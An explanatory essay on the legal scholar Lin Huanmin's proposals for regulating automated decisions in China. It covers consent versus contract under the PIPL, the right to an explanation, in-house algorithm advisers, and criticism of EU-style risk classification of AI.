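# Lin Huanmin on regulating algorithms and designing a Chinese AI law

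## Lin Huanmin's work and the legal questions behind it

Lin Huanmin (林洹民) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on automated decision-making, personal data and the design of a law on artificial intelligence (AI). Automated decision-making means using a computer program to assess people from their data and make decisions about them, such as whether to lend them money or what price to show them. Lin writes mostly in Chinese, for other lawyers. Throughout this work, Lin considers who should check these programs and what people can do about decisions that go against them.

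In 2022 Lin was a lecturer at Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School, according to the author note in Lin's *个人数据交易的双重法律构造* (2022) ("The Dual Legal Structure of Personal Data Transactions"), published in the journal 法学研究. A database record for Lin's *论人工智能立法的基本路径* (2024) ("On the Basic Path of AI Legislation"), published in 中国法学 (China Legal Science), instead lists the law school of the Central University of Finance and Economics. Lin may have changed jobs, or the record may contain a cataloguing mistake. The 2024 affiliation is less certain because a database entry is weaker evidence than a journal's own author note. Neither document gives Lin's degrees, but the 2022 article relies heavily on German commentaries and court judgments and takes much of its method from German private law.

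Lin's first proposals were about algorithms. In about 2019 Lin asked who should supervise automated decisions, and proposed a new post, the data activity adviser. About a year later Lin asked which private rights people should hold against a company that decides by algorithm. A private right is one that a person can enforce against another person or a company without waiting for a regulator. Two pieces from about 2022 consider how far the rules for an algorithm should depend on its risk, and what the right to an explanation means under the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's general data protection statute. In the article on data transactions, from the same year, Lin asks whether someone who agrees to a contract has thereby consented to the use of their data. The 2024 article is about the approach an AI law should take. In its abstract Lin argues that managing AI by risk is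 not the obvious choice, and that the law has to deal with AI both as a field of research and as a tool that changes other activities.

### How a program decides about a person

Wang Menglu (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, explains algorithmic decisions with the usual example of a loan. The lender's engineers first decide what to predict, in this case whether a customer is creditworthy. They gather data on many customers, which may include online shopping and social network activity, and train a model on it. Training identifies the inputs that bear on creditworthiness and gives each one a weight. The model then combines a new applicant's inputs into a score, which the lender uses to decide whether to lend. The engineers keep feeding in new data, so the weights may change over time.

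Credit scoring can go wrong without anyone acting in bad faith. Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, built its systems on massive amounts of data about people who do much of their business online, and Wang Menglu warns that such a system may undervalue customers who are rarely online and leave little data. Records can also be wrong. In the first quarter of 2022, Chinese regulators fined 21 banking institutions a total of 87.6 million yuan for faults in data governance and reporting. The fines covered matters such as inaccurate reports to regulators, so they are only indirect evidence about credit scores. But banks are among the most closely supervised firms in the country, and less supervised firms probably don't keep better records.

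A bad decision that involves no mistake is harder for a lawyer to deal with. A lending model scores applicants on traits they share with other people in the same risk group. Even with accurate data and sound statistics, it may refuse an applicant who would have repaid, because people who look similar on paper often did not. The PIPL grants a right to correct one's data, but this doesn't help an applicant whose data is already correct.

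Companies can also abuse algorithms deliberately. Wang Menglu says firms that arrange loans could rig a scoring system to make their customers look more creditworthy and so increase borrowing. Chinese writers worry at least as much about 大数据杀熟 (roughly, "using big data to fleece regulars"), in which a platform works out which customers will buy anyway and charges them more.

### Why the reasons may stay hidden

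The applicant may ask the lender why it refused the loan. With an older kind of program, the answer is easy to find because a programmer wrote the rule ("refuse anyone with two missed payments") and can point to it. A machine-learning model may have no such line. Its rule is a large set of weights from training, and engineers can read every weight and still be unable to tell which consideration led to the refusal. The firm that uses the model may therefore not know the reason either, which is called the "black box" problem.

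In *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity*, Sylvia Lu attributes opacity to technical complexity, to companies' claims that their models are trade secrets, and to outsiders' inability to see how companies manage those models. The distinction matters because a court can order a company to disclose a trade secret, but not to give a reason that nobody there knows.

Scholars disagree about how much of the technical problem remains. An Jincheng (安晋城, 2023), in *算法透明层次论* ("On the Levels of Algorithmic Transparency"), thinks that research on explainable AI has advanced quickly enough to be useful to the law. Engineers can build a model that people can follow from the start, or they can explain a model's decision afterwards. They can also write the explanation for specialists who want to understand the model, or for the people affected by its results. However, an explanation made afterwards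 is a reconstruction, and it may sound convincing without showing how the model arrived at its score.

Chinese scholars also disagree about the value of transparency, with some thinking it very important and others thinking it achieves almost nothing. An Jincheng supports it partly because it helps engineers improve a system and helps a firm show that its system works properly. Transparency also lets people keep a check on those who hold power through algorithms, which An Jincheng connects with human dignity. If that is right, an explanation has some value to an applicant even if the refusal is not overturned.

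### Public law and private law

The applicant's options depend on whether public or private law applies. Public law covers relations between the state and the people and firms under its authority. Under public law, a regulator can require lenders to test their models, inspect the lenders and fine those that don't comply. The applicant doesn't have to prove anything, or even know there was a problem, but the fine goes to the state and the applicant still has no loan. Private law covers relations between people and companies as legal equals. Under private law, the applicant can sue for breach of contract or for harm and win damages, but has to find out what happened, prove it and pay for the case. The sum at stake is often small, and a customer who overpaid for a taxi by a few yuan is unlikely to sue.

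Before the PIPL, Chinese scholars disagreed over whether private or public law should protect personal data, as Wang Qinghua (汪庆华, 2022) describes in *个人信息权的体系化解释* ("A Systematic Interpretation of the Right to Personal Information"). Supporters of private law treated personal data as part of a person's general personality rights, or as a kind of property, and wanted people to sue over its misuse. Their view is reflected in the Civil Code's chapter on privacy and personal information. Supporters of public law thought that private claims would face difficulties that only public-law mechanisms could overcome, and some scholars wanted both. Wang Qinghua reads the PIPL as mainly a public-law statute that works alongside the Civil Code, and considers the rights it gives people, such as the rights to consult, copy, correct and delete their data, a new kind of public-law right.

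That reading leaves open which of its articles a person can enforce in court, and against whom. In *个人信息保护中的主观公权利* ("Subjective Public Rights in Personal Information Protection"), Han Siyang (韩思阳, 2023) offers a test for cases where a regulator acts against a company and the person whose data the company holds is a third party. An article that protects only private interests gives that person a private right, while one that also protects the public interest gives them a public-law right against the state. Han Siyang worries that without such a line, regulators will intervene in matters that people should settle between themselves. Many articles of a data protection statute plausibly protect both interests, so the test's result would depend heavily on how a court described each article's purpose.

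The distinction between public and private law also affects the right to an explanation. In *算法解释权场景化配置的公私法区分与合作* ("Public and Private Law in Allocating the Right to Algorithmic Explanation"), Yang Jianxun (阳建勋, 2026) treats this right as a public-law claim in the public sphere, open even to people whom a decision harms only indirectly. In the private sphere, Yang Jianxun limits it to people who have a particular legal relationship with the decision-maker and whose interests the decision greatly affects. Large platforms fall in between because they are private companies with something close to public power.

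### Lin on contract and consent

Lin approaches the same boundary from private law. The data-transactions article begins by arguing that Chinese courts and data markets mistakenly treat a person's consent to data use as a way of accepting a contract. If the two were the same, the Civil Code and the PIPL would contradict each other on several points.

| | Accepting a contract (Civil Code) | Consenting to data use (PIPL) |
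|---|---|---|
| Form | Conduct can be enough | Consent must be explicit |
| Age for acting alone | 18 for full capacity | 14 |
| Taking it back | Only until the acceptance arrives | At any time |
| Effect | Binds both sides | Makes otherwise unlawful data use lawful |

Lin proposes treating a data transaction as two acts, a contract and a consent to data processing, and having courts judge each under its own statute. In a German case, shoppers made a contract with the operator of a discount card called HappyDigits by using the card. The contract was valid, but the processing of their data was unlawful because they had not clearly agreed to it. Consent can also exist without a contract. When a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, sued over its new privacy policy, the Beijing Internet Court treated the policy as an offer to change a contract. In Lin's view, the user had only consented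 to data processing, so there was no contract to change.

The PIPL lets a company process data without consent where a contract requires it. Lin argues that this exception covers data that merely helps to carry out the contract, such as a user's location in a navigation app, but not data that is itself what the company is bargaining for. Without some such limit, a company could easily avoid the consent rules by writing the data collection into the contract. European regulators read the equivalent European rule in a similarly narrow way.

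Lin is less convincing on the withdrawal of consent. A person may withdraw consent at any time, and no contract can remove that right. But if the person promised the data in a valid contract and withdraws without good reason, Lin would let the company end the contract and claim damages. This protects companies that have planned around the data, but it makes the right weaker than it looks in the statute, because someone who has accepted discounts or loyalty points in return for data may have to pay damages for withdrawing.

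Two of the article's arguments apply to automated decisions. The PIPL lists what a company must tell people before it processes their data, but for ordinary data the list omits possible harm. Lin points out that a company can infer sensitive facts from a mass of ordinary data, and proposes filling the gap with consumer law and the Civil Code's rules on honest dealing before a contract. Lin also argues that a bad purpose can invalidate the contract itself. If a platform collects data to find regular buyers and raise their prices, the processing is unlawful even with clear consent, and the contract behind it is generally void. A customer could rely on this argument without a regulator, but would first have to show the platform's purpose, which the algorithm's opacity makes difficult.

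### The Chinese rules

China has no single statute on algorithms. The rules that matter here came out over about seven years:

- **2016:** the Cybersecurity Law sets conditions for network operators that collect and use personal information.
- **June 2021:** the Data Security Law adds duties to keep data secure.
- **20 August 2021:** the legislature passes the PIPL, in force from 1 November 2021.
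- **17 September 2021:** the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and other bodies publish a three-year plan for governing algorithms.
- **31 December 2021:** the Cyberspace Administration and three other departments issue provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force from 1 March 2022.
- **2023:** interim measures on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, take effect on 15 August.

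Some accounts, including a Chinese article translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, date the recommendation provisions to 4 January 2022, while Wang Menglu gives the December date. The PIPL matters most for Lin's subject. China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021) described it as the first Chinese regulation of automated decision-making, requiring platforms to assess an algorithm's effects beforehand and making them liable for its results afterwards. The recommendation provisions cover services that choose what people see online, while the 2023 measures cover what a system generates. Wang Menglu also lists standards and an ethics code, none legally binding, including central bank standards on the security and explainability of algorithms in finance.

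Lin's earliest proposals, from about 2019, predate everything on this list except the Cybersecurity Law, so they concern what Chinese law should contain. By 2022 Lin had a statute to interpret, and much of the data-transactions article is a close reading of its clauses. The 2024 article returns to designing law, when China had rules for recommendation and generative services but still no general law on AI.

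## Supervising automated decisions and giving individuals rights against them

In 2019 Lin published an article in the journal 法律科学 titled, in translation, "Legal Regulation of Automated Decision Algorithms: A Dual Path of Supervision Centred on the Data Activity Adviser". Li Dan (2021), in *算法歧视消费者* ("Algorithmic Discrimination Against Consumers"), cites it when proposing an "algorithm adviser" inside companies. The two paths are therefore most likely an adviser who checks the algorithm from inside the company and a regulator who checks it from outside. Lin's title doesn't specify who appoints the adviser or what protects them. Li Dan answers some of these questions, but Lin's rules may differ.

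An invented example shows what each legal tool can do. Mei runs a small shop and applies for a 50,000-yuan loan through a lender's app. She has let the app read her online shopping history in return for a 200-yuan voucher. The lender's model scores her on that history, her repayment record and her home address, and the app rejects her application within seconds.

### The adviser inside the firm

Li Dan takes the model from Germany, where, according to Li Dan, internet companies must employ someone to check whether their data activities comply with the law. Li Dan favours it because it respects public authority while leaving companies as free as possible to run their business. In China, internet companies that meet certain conditions, including size, would have to hire an adviser who knows both the technology and the law.

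The adviser would disclose what data the company used to design and run its algorithm, so that officials investigating the company could check how it got the data. Officials can't learn what rule a model follows from the data alone, so the adviser would also explain the model's procedure and particular results. To protect the company's technology and intellectual property, Li Dan would let the company limit these disclosures to law enforcement agencies. If a regulator looked into Mei's lender, the adviser could explain why the model uses home addresses and how much they matter, but Mei would have no right to hear the explanation.

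Independence is a bigger worry. The adviser is paid by the company whose algorithm they check, and Li Dan proposes no rule against sacking an adviser who finds a problem. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from telling a data protection officer how to do the job, and from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it. Article 52 of the PIPL also requires some organisations to name a responsible officer, but gives that officer no such protection.

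| | Li Dan's algorithm adviser | EU data protection officer | Officer under PIPL Article 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Internet companies that meet certain conditions, including size | Public bodies, and firms whose core work involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data | Organisations whose data processing passes a threshold that the internet regulator sets |
| Main work | Disclosing data sources and explaining the algorithm | Advising on data protection law and monitoring compliance | Supervising data processing and protective measures |
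| Independence | No specific protection | No instructions, and no dismissal for doing the job | No specific protection |
| Link to the regulator | Explains the algorithm to enforcement agencies | Cooperates with the regulator and acts as its contact | The organisation reports the officer's name and contact details |

The EU and PIPL officers deal with personal data in general. They would ask whether Mei's lender may hold her address, and they might help assess the risks of scoring her. Li Dan's adviser would also have to explain how the model used the address, which takes statistical skill that many data protection lawyers don't have.

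Besides an adviser inside the company, Li Dan wants industry associations to review algorithms and public authorities to punish discrimination. The adviser has little influence over a company that doesn't fear a fine, but can help regulators who would otherwise have to make sense of an unfamiliar model by themselves.

### What an individual can demand

Even if both checks work, Mei may get nothing. The regulator may have bigger cases or find that the lender's model is sound on average. She may need the private rights that Lin took up in about 2020, and Lin's article on data transactions gives a reason for such rights to last. A company keeps collecting data long after a customer agrees, and the risk of leaks, misuse and unfair pricing grows with the amount it holds. Customers can't foresee all this when they tap "agree", so they need to be able to act later.

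Mei can bring her claims against the lender, because it decides how to use her data. Before she agrees, the lender must tell her who it is, what data it wants and why. Lin would also require it to warn her of possible harm, for example that her shopping history could count against her in a loan application. A lender that deliberately hid this risk would owe her damages. In Lin's view, Mei keeps her rights to see, correct and delete her data throughout the processing, and a contract term that restricts them is invalid.

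Sun Yueyuan and Xu Jianfeng (2024) propose a similar set of rights in the abstract of *商业算法自动化决策的私权构建与实现* ("Private Rights Construction and Implementation of Business Algorithmic Automated Decision-Making"). Their open-ended "bundle" centers on the rights to know about an algorithm, to have it explained and to refuse its decisions. Statutes already grant some of the rights in the bundle, and Sun and Xu would derive others from more basic rights.

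Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (2025) write in *从消费者权到个人信息保护* ("From Consumer Rights to Personal Information Protection") that successful claims over algorithmic price discrimination are extremely rare. Li Dan describes a case that helps to explain why. A customer sued the company behind Meituan, a food delivery platform, after paying different delivery fees on two orders of the same food from the same restaurant to the same address. The customer lost because the court accepted that the orders came at different times and that the company adjusts its fees to the volume of orders. That may well have been the true reason for the difference, but the customer had no way to check it.

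### Article 24 and the right to an explanation

Article 24 of the PIPL comes closest to giving Mei what she needs. It requires companies to make automated decisions transparent and their results fair, and bans unreasonable differences in price and other terms. For personalised marketing, companies must offer an option that ignores personal traits or an easy way to refuse. The third paragraph, which matters most to Mei, applies when an automated decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests. That person can ask the company to explain the decision, and can refuse it if the company made it solely by automated means.

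Article 50 of the PIPL lets people sue when a company rejects a request to exercise their rights, so Mei can enforce her claim herself, even though Wang Qinghua's public-law reading of the statute might suggest that she has to go through a regulator.

The harder question is how much the lender has to tell Mei. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), who work at a Shanghai district court, complain in the abstract of *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* ("Judicial Development and Review of the Rules on Algorithmic Explanation") that the paragraph is vague and leaves courts without consistent standards. They propose that a court first decide whether the decision had a major effect, then review the explanation's content and how detailed it should be in that setting, and finally apply ordinary civil liability. A loan refusal could plausibly count as a major effect for a small shop owner. A useful explanation would tell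 Mei which factors counted most against her and whether a different address would have changed the result.

Wang Yuan (2022), in the abstract of *完全自动化决策拒绝权之正当性及其实现路径* ("The Legitimacy and Realization of the Right to Refuse Solely Automated Decision-Making"), contrasts China's right to refuse with EU law, which generally prohibits fully automated decisions, with exceptions. Wang Yuan interprets the EU rule as a duty on the company to involve a human. Chinese law leaves it to the individual to object, which brings in a human less directly and puts a lighter burden on AI companies. Wang Yuan thinks people can use the right before, during or after a decision, but only if the decision is fully automated and has a major effect on them.

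A lender could try to avoid the first condition by having an employee approve every refusal with a click. Courts would then have to decide whether the employee really considered the application. The right entitles Mei only to a second review, and even a careful human reviewer may refuse her again.

### Public bodies and companies

The PIPL covers state bodies as well as companies, as Wang Liming points out in the slides *個人信息保護法的亮點與適用* ("Highlights and Application of the Personal Information Protection Law"). Yang Xiaoqiang and Wang Sen (2023), in *税权均衡* ("Balancing Tax Powers"), argue that the PIPL's right to an explanation is hard to apply directly to tax authorities because a taxpayer and a tax office aren't equals. They favor checks on state power and remedies for taxpayers. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* ("Rule-of-Law Risks of Digitally Empowered Government Regulation"),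 would give people a right to refuse automated decisions by regulators, limit what regulators may automate, and require explanations and audit trails.

Lin's reasoning about data transactions also treats public bodies and companies differently. It relies mainly on contract and consent, and a tax office usually needs neither. Lin notes that the PIPL has a separate legal basis for processing data to carry out statutory duties. Withdrawing consent would therefore be useless against a tax inspector, though it may work against a lender.

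Yang Jianxun also distinguishes the public sphere from the private. Yang puts basic rights first in the public sphere and weighs an algorithm's efficiency against its fairness in the private one. For large platforms, Yang would use that balancing test to decide who holds the right and also let basic rights limit what a platform may do.

Mei could fail that test, because it requires a particular legal relationship with the decision-maker, and the lender refused her a loan, so they have no contract. Lin's article on data transactions offers a way around this. It doesn't discuss the explanation right, but it treats data processing as a legal relationship separate from any contract. Mei has had that relationship with the lender since it began processing her data. If a court accepted this as the "particular legal relationship", rejected applicants could demand explanations too. They should be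 able to, since they are the people most likely to want one.

### The case against transparency

In *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The Myth of the Algorithmic Transparency Principle"), Shen Weiwei (2019) thinks lawyers expect far too much from transparency. Shen defines it narrowly, as a duty to disclose an algorithm's source code, inputs and outputs in advance, and argues that such disclosure is often neither feasible nor necessary.

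Disclosing how an algorithm works may not be feasible because it conflicts with other interests. If an airport published its rule for choosing passengers for extra checks, terrorists could plan around it. Google once published its search ranking method, and spam sites used it to raise their rankings until Google began disclosing less. In lending, banks cite their customers' privacy and their own trade secrets as reasons not to disclose.

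Even when disclosure is possible, Shen doubts it helps much. Most people can't read code, and experts struggle to predict how the parts of a complex system will interact. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. A company can also hide the important facts in a mass of irrelevant material. And people who understand a published rule still can't be sure anyone applied it to them. Shen takes this point from the case of Eric Loomis, an American defendant whom a program called COMPAS rated as likely to reoffend. Shen would mostly leave the technology alone and hold companies responsible for its results.

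Much of this argument doesn't apply to the explanation right, because Mei asks her question after the decision and doesn't want the lender's code. Shen lists explanation among the after-the-fact tools that computing professionals prefer, along with audits and redress. The objection also doesn't rule out Lin's proposal for warnings before a contract, because a lender can describe possible harm to customers without publishing any code. Xu Feng (2019) takes a similar middle position in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* ("Legal Regulation of the AI Algorithm Black Box"), accepting secrecy as the general rule but proposing that companies give a short account of an algorithm's logic, assumptions, risks and major changes.

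Shen's remarks on machine learning are harder to answer. The engineers who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, were weak players themselves and couldn't explain each of its moves. A lender's engineers may likewise be unable to explain a refusal. Shen adds that a model which keeps learning is already out of date by the time a company discloses it. Lenders can deal with this by storing the model version and inputs behind each refusal. But those records don't solve the problem of explaining the refusal, so any explanation Mei receives may be partly a reconstruction.

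But holding companies responsible for results doesn't work well without explanations either, because someone has to show that a result was wrong, and the Meituan customer couldn't. Mei could learn from even a rough explanation that the lender had wrongly recorded a missed payment. The right to an explanation is probably most useful for catching mistakes like this.

### Why Lin separates the contract from the consent

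Mei could also try to take back the data used in the decision. Whether she can depends on whether, in Lin's terms, she entered a contract or gave consent when she accepted the voucher.

Lin's first reason for the division is that trading data differs from selling shares. China's big data exchanges copied the stock market's one-off transfers and exclusive control, and they attracted little business. Buyers want data that stays up to date, so the seller has to keep collecting it and both sides keep access to it. The person the data describes also keeps rights over it. Mei agrees in a moment, but the processing may go on for years and carries most of the danger. So Lin thinks the processing needs its own rules and can't simply count as the lender carrying out a contract.

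Consent to data processing also differs in kind from a contract. A contract binds people because they intended to be bound. Lin doubts that people who tap "agree" on a privacy policy intend this, since they mostly want to use the app. Their consent has legal effect only because the statute gives it that effect, so lawyers call it a quasi-legal act. This difference also explains why the law can set a lower age for consent than for contracts.

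Wang Liming instead treats the PIPL's private-law rules as special rules and the Civil Code as the general law. Lin thinks this can't settle conflicts between the two statutes, because either can look like the special one. The PIPL is more specific about data, while the Civil Code is more specific about contracts. Having each statute govern a different act avoids this problem.

A court then has to judge each act separately. In China's first well-known face recognition case, a visitor bought an annual pass to a wildlife park in Hangzhou. Lin considers the contract valid, but says the park still needed the visitor's explicit consent to process fingerprints and facial data. Conversely, a company that promises not to let a contractor process a customer's data and then does so breaks the contract, but the processing may still be lawful because the PIPL allows companies to outsource it without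 new consent.

Missing consent does not invalidate the contract, but if the contract calls for more data than the service needs, Lin would strike out the demand for the extra data and keep the rest. This could help Mei with her address. In a footnote, Lin says that an address may be necessary to calculate a credit score but should fail the necessity test because it can also lead to regional discrimination. That stretches the meaning of "necessary" a long way. A lender would reply that the address helps to predict repayment, and a court might find it easier to deal with discrimination under Article 24.

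### Withdrawing consent after the refusal

Mei's voucher complicates her position. Lin thinks consent can also count as acceptance of a contract, but only where the company offers something extra for the data, such as a discount or loyalty points. Lin's model is a German case about the Payback loyalty card, in which the court considered each term separately. It found that agreeing to the use of data for advertising in return for discounts was part of a contract, while the terms on birth dates and data transfers only gave customers information. On this approach, Mei probably has a contract with the lender about her shopping history, even though she never got a loan.

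She can still withdraw her consent. The lender must then stop using her shopping history and delete it, unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. The withdrawal does not affect earlier processing, so the refusal stands. If she applies again, the lender will have to score her without that history, which may help her or may leave the lender with too little information to approve a loan.

Lin wouldn't let a court force Mei to keep consenting, but Mei could still owe damages under her voucher contract, because Lin allows them when someone withdraws consent without good reason. Lin doesn't define a good reason. Losing a loan because of data the lender never warned her about surely ought to be one. Otherwise Mei could owe money to the company that refused her the loan.

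## Sorting AI by risk and the limits of the EU model

A program that recommends songs and one that refuses loans both make automated decisions about people, but a regulator who put equal effort into both would waste much of it. In about 2022, Lin proposed identifying the risks of automated decision algorithms and regulating them differently according to those risks. This would guide regulators and in-house checkers such as the data activity adviser. Two years later, Lin argued that an AI law need not be built on risk management.

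### Identifying risks and matching rules to them

The dangers in Lin's article on data transactions, such as leaks, unfair pricing and regional discrimination, need different rules. Better security prevents leaks, but it doesn't help an applicant whom a lender marks down for living in a poor district.

*个人征信机构自动化决策的风险识别与区分规制* (2024) ("Regulation of Automated Decision-making by Personal Credit Reporting Agencies") takes the same two steps for credit agencies. According to its abstract, a service for looking up credit records carries the black box risk, while services that rate borrowers or detect fraud also carry a risk of discrimination. Chinese law already gives individuals rights, requires transparency from companies and provides for outside supervision. The article finds each of these measures too weak alone and proposes combining public and private law, depending on what is at issue and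 what works. Lin may draw the lines differently, but the example shows that one company can need several sets of rules.

Wang Ying (2022), in an article that CSIS translated, sorts algorithms by the type and severity of the harm they do. The types are labelling, manipulating and discriminating against people. China's recommendation provisions contain separate rules for each type. They ban user labels built on illegal or harmful keywords, require platforms that dispatch workers to protect their pay and rest, and prohibit unreasonable price differences. The draft also banned "discriminatory or biased" labels, but the drafters dropped this. Wang Ying approves because the phrase was too vague to apply.

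The PIPL leaves part of the sorting to companies. China Justice Observer explains that the advance assessment under Article 55 must cover the level of risk and whether the company's safeguards match it. A lender would therefore assess its own lending model and have an obvious incentive to be lenient.

### Lin's objections in 2024

In the abstract of the 2024 article, Lin names two problems with the risk management approach, which sorts AI systems into classes by risk and attaches legal duties to each class. Risks are hard to assess and classify, and the approach lets harm happen. Lin concludes that it is not the obvious choice for an AI law. The English abstract says only that it isn't "a perfect choice", which is a much weaker claim because few people would call the approach perfect.

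A standard definition of risk shows why it is hard to assess. Song Hualin, in *论风险分级分类规制的法治化* (2025) ("On Bringing Risk Classification under the Rule of Law"), describes risk as, in a sense, the total harm from an event multiplied by its probability over a given period. If an accident would cost 10 million yuan and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the risk is 100,000 yuan a year. If the chance is really 10%, the risk is 1 million yuan a year. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because they have long records, but a new AI system has no such record. Many of its harms also have no price, so a legislator who wants a single ranking has to decide how a privacy violation compares with a broken leg.

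Lin states the complaint about harm in a single phrase, 放任损害发生 ("letting harm happen"). 放任 is a strong verb, which China's Criminal Law uses for people who know that their conduct will cause harm and let it happen. Lin probably reasons that a regulator who sets an acceptable level of risk also accepts the harm that remains below it. The American law professor Margot Kaminski has a related worry, according to a summary on the AI company Imbue's website. She describes emerging AI risk regulation as light-touch law that relies on impact assessments and companies' own precautions, and largely leaves out individual rights and claims for damages.

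### The EU's classes

Lin's abstract doesn't mention the EU's AI Act. The Act is the best-known law that sorts AI by risk, so it is a natural target for Lin's objections, but applying them to it is an inference from a general argument.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, in *人工智能立法* (2024) ("AI Legislation"), describe its classes as a pyramid, with a few banned practices at the top and most ordinary software at the bottom. In the 2024 text the classes work roughly as follows:

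| Class | What falls into it | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Harmful manipulation, exploiting people's age, disability or poverty, social scoring, and most live face recognition by police in public | A ban |
| High risk | Listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety parts of some regulated products | Risk management, good data, technical documents, records, human oversight, accuracy and security |
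| Limited risk | Chatbots and deepfakes, for example | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content |
| Minimal risk | Everything else, such as spam filters | Staff who know enough about AI, and voluntary codes of conduct |

Despite the ban, police may use live face recognition in some cases, such as a search for victims of particular crimes, if a court or an independent authority approves. In an emergency, they can start before approval. The Act also exempts military systems and systems built purely for scientific research.

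The Act's history gives some support to Lin Huanmin's point about classification. Lin Ching-Fu, a law professor in Taiwan, recounts in *歐盟《人工智慧法》之制度設計、規範內涵與治理侷限* (2025) ("The EU AI Act's Institutional Design, Content and Limits") that the European Commission published its draft in April 2021. ChatGPT then appeared and didn't fit the planned framework, which was one reason the draft then changed so much. The original classes assumed that each system had a particular purpose, but a general language model can draft a poem or assess a job application. The final Act has separate duties for such models.

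### A general model in a hiring office

Suppose a logistics company pays for a general chatbot that its staff use to write emails. The main duty under the Act falls on the supplier, which must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Then the recruitment manager uploads 2,000 job applications and asks the chatbot to rank them. The model hasn't changed, but the company is now using it for hiring, which is on the Act's high-risk list.

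The Act covers this case in Article 25, which gives a company that turns a general system to a high-risk purpose the duties of a high-risk provider. Article 6 exempts some minor tasks, such as putting files in order, but not systems that profile people, and ranking applicants on their personal data almost certainly counts as profiling. The Act's classes therefore already depend largely on use, and critics would be wrong to say that they attach to a technology regardless of how it is used.

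Lin's objection still applies. The company that built the model can't assess the risk of every use its customers will find. The logistics company can assess its own use, but the recruitment manager may not realise that uploading some files has put the company in a different legal class. The class is also broad. Ranking people for two weeks of holiday work and for a lifelong career are both high-risk uses, although a wrong rejection does far more harm in the second case.

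In the abstract of *人工智能风险的法律规制* ("The Legal Regulation of AI Risks", 2024), Ding Xiaodong goes further, calling the Act's risk levels unscientific and rigid. Ding blames the attempt to regulate all AI risk uniformly, which puts dangerous products and threats to fundamental rights into one scheme. Ding would regulate whoever applies the AI, or the product that contains it. In the hiring case, this gives much the same result as Article 25, with most of the responsibility on the employer.

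### The harm that remains

Suppose the logistics company does everything the Act requires. It tests the system, keeps records and has a trained employee review the rankings, but the system still screens out ten of 200 applicants who would have done the job well. The Act allows for this because Article 9 requires providers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, not to eliminate it.

The Act goes beyond risk management by giving the ten applicants some recourse. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects them. But the Act gives them no right to damages. The Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025, so the applicants have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination. An explanation may also be of limited use to them. Lin Ching-Fu describes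 Uber and Ola drivers who lost their work through automated decisions and persuaded a Dutch court that the platforms had to explain those decisions. The drivers could find out how the systems worked, but data protection law gave them no way to challenge whether the platforms should be using such systems.

Harm below the high-risk line is a bigger problem for the EU model. Using AI to charge loyal customers a little more isn't on the Act's high-risk list. Each customer loses very little, but a large platform can do it to millions. The PIPL's ban on unreasonable price differences applies regardless of how risky the algorithm is. Song supports risk classes but lists the neglect of low risks among their weaknesses.

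All safety law tolerates some harm, though. Governments license drivers knowing that some will cause accidents, and the victims can sue. The important question is whether people can still claim compensation when a company has followed the rules. In the abstract of *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* (2025) ("Conflicts and Corrections in the Attribution Logic of AI Tort Legislation"), Xu Rongling warns against using EU-style risk levels to decide who pays for harm, because this confuses the regulator's job with the court's. Ding would also use ordinary claims for damages to deal with harm from AI in the market. On this view, Lin's complaint is a better reason to keep private claims alongside risk classes than to abandon the classes.

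### Why legislators like risk classes

Regulators have limited staff, and risk classes help them decide where to look first. Song bases the case for classification on proportionality, the principle that the state should interfere no more than its purpose requires. An agency can ban an activity or require a licence when the risk is high, and can ask for registration or disclosure and let companies regulate themselves when it is low. Krafft, Zweig and König also start from the observation, in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, that applications of algorithmic decision-making differ widely in risk.

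Sorting AI by risk lets companies learn their duties before they spend money. Recruitment is on the EU list, so an employer can budget for testing. If the law only held employers responsible for unfair results, they wouldn't know what it required until a court ruled. Applicants benefit too. Most never learn that a program rejected them, so they never sue. Individual rights mostly can't protect them, but duties that apply before anyone complains can.

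Song also proposes a partial solution to the difficulty of classification, in which the legislature would describe the classes broadly and agencies would write the detailed criteria. The agencies would follow a procedure designed to keep the criteria democratic and reasonable. This division of work would make the classes easier to update, but agencies would still have to estimate risks they know little about.

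Recent Chinese papers differ on how much of the risk-based approach to keep. Wang Yi, in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) ("Rebuilding the Purpose of AI Legislation around Trustworthiness"), would keep graded classes but fit them to context, and notes the criticism that the EU's strict levels make it harder for small firms to innovate. *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("China's AI Legislation"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, warns that a law built only around a list of risks treats AI as uniform. Ji Weidong and Zhao Zerui, in the abstract of *法律如何实现动态治理* (2025) ("How Can Law Realize Dynamic Governance"), call the EU's approach static, along with American self-regulation and Japanese soft law. If they are right, dropping risk classes wouldn't by itself make a law more flexible.

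### Classes that move with the context

Xu and Zhang want China to adopt the EU's idea of graded risk without its fixed grades. A regulator would assign a risk level in each setting based on how many people the system reaches, how mature the technology is, how likely accidents are, how far the damage would spread and which interests are at stake. Self-driving cars might start as high-risk and move down as the technology and the roads improve. Xu and Zhang fear that a fixed label, even if it made sense at first, will keep a technology off the market after it has become safer.

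They also worry that the EU's ban on manipulation could cover ordinary shopping recommendations. They would allow the recommendations on Douyin and Taobao but ban practices such as signing customers up for renewals without their consent. The worry seems overstated, because the EU ban applies only where manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Companies can also renew subscriptions without consent and without AI, so consumer law is a better place for that rule.

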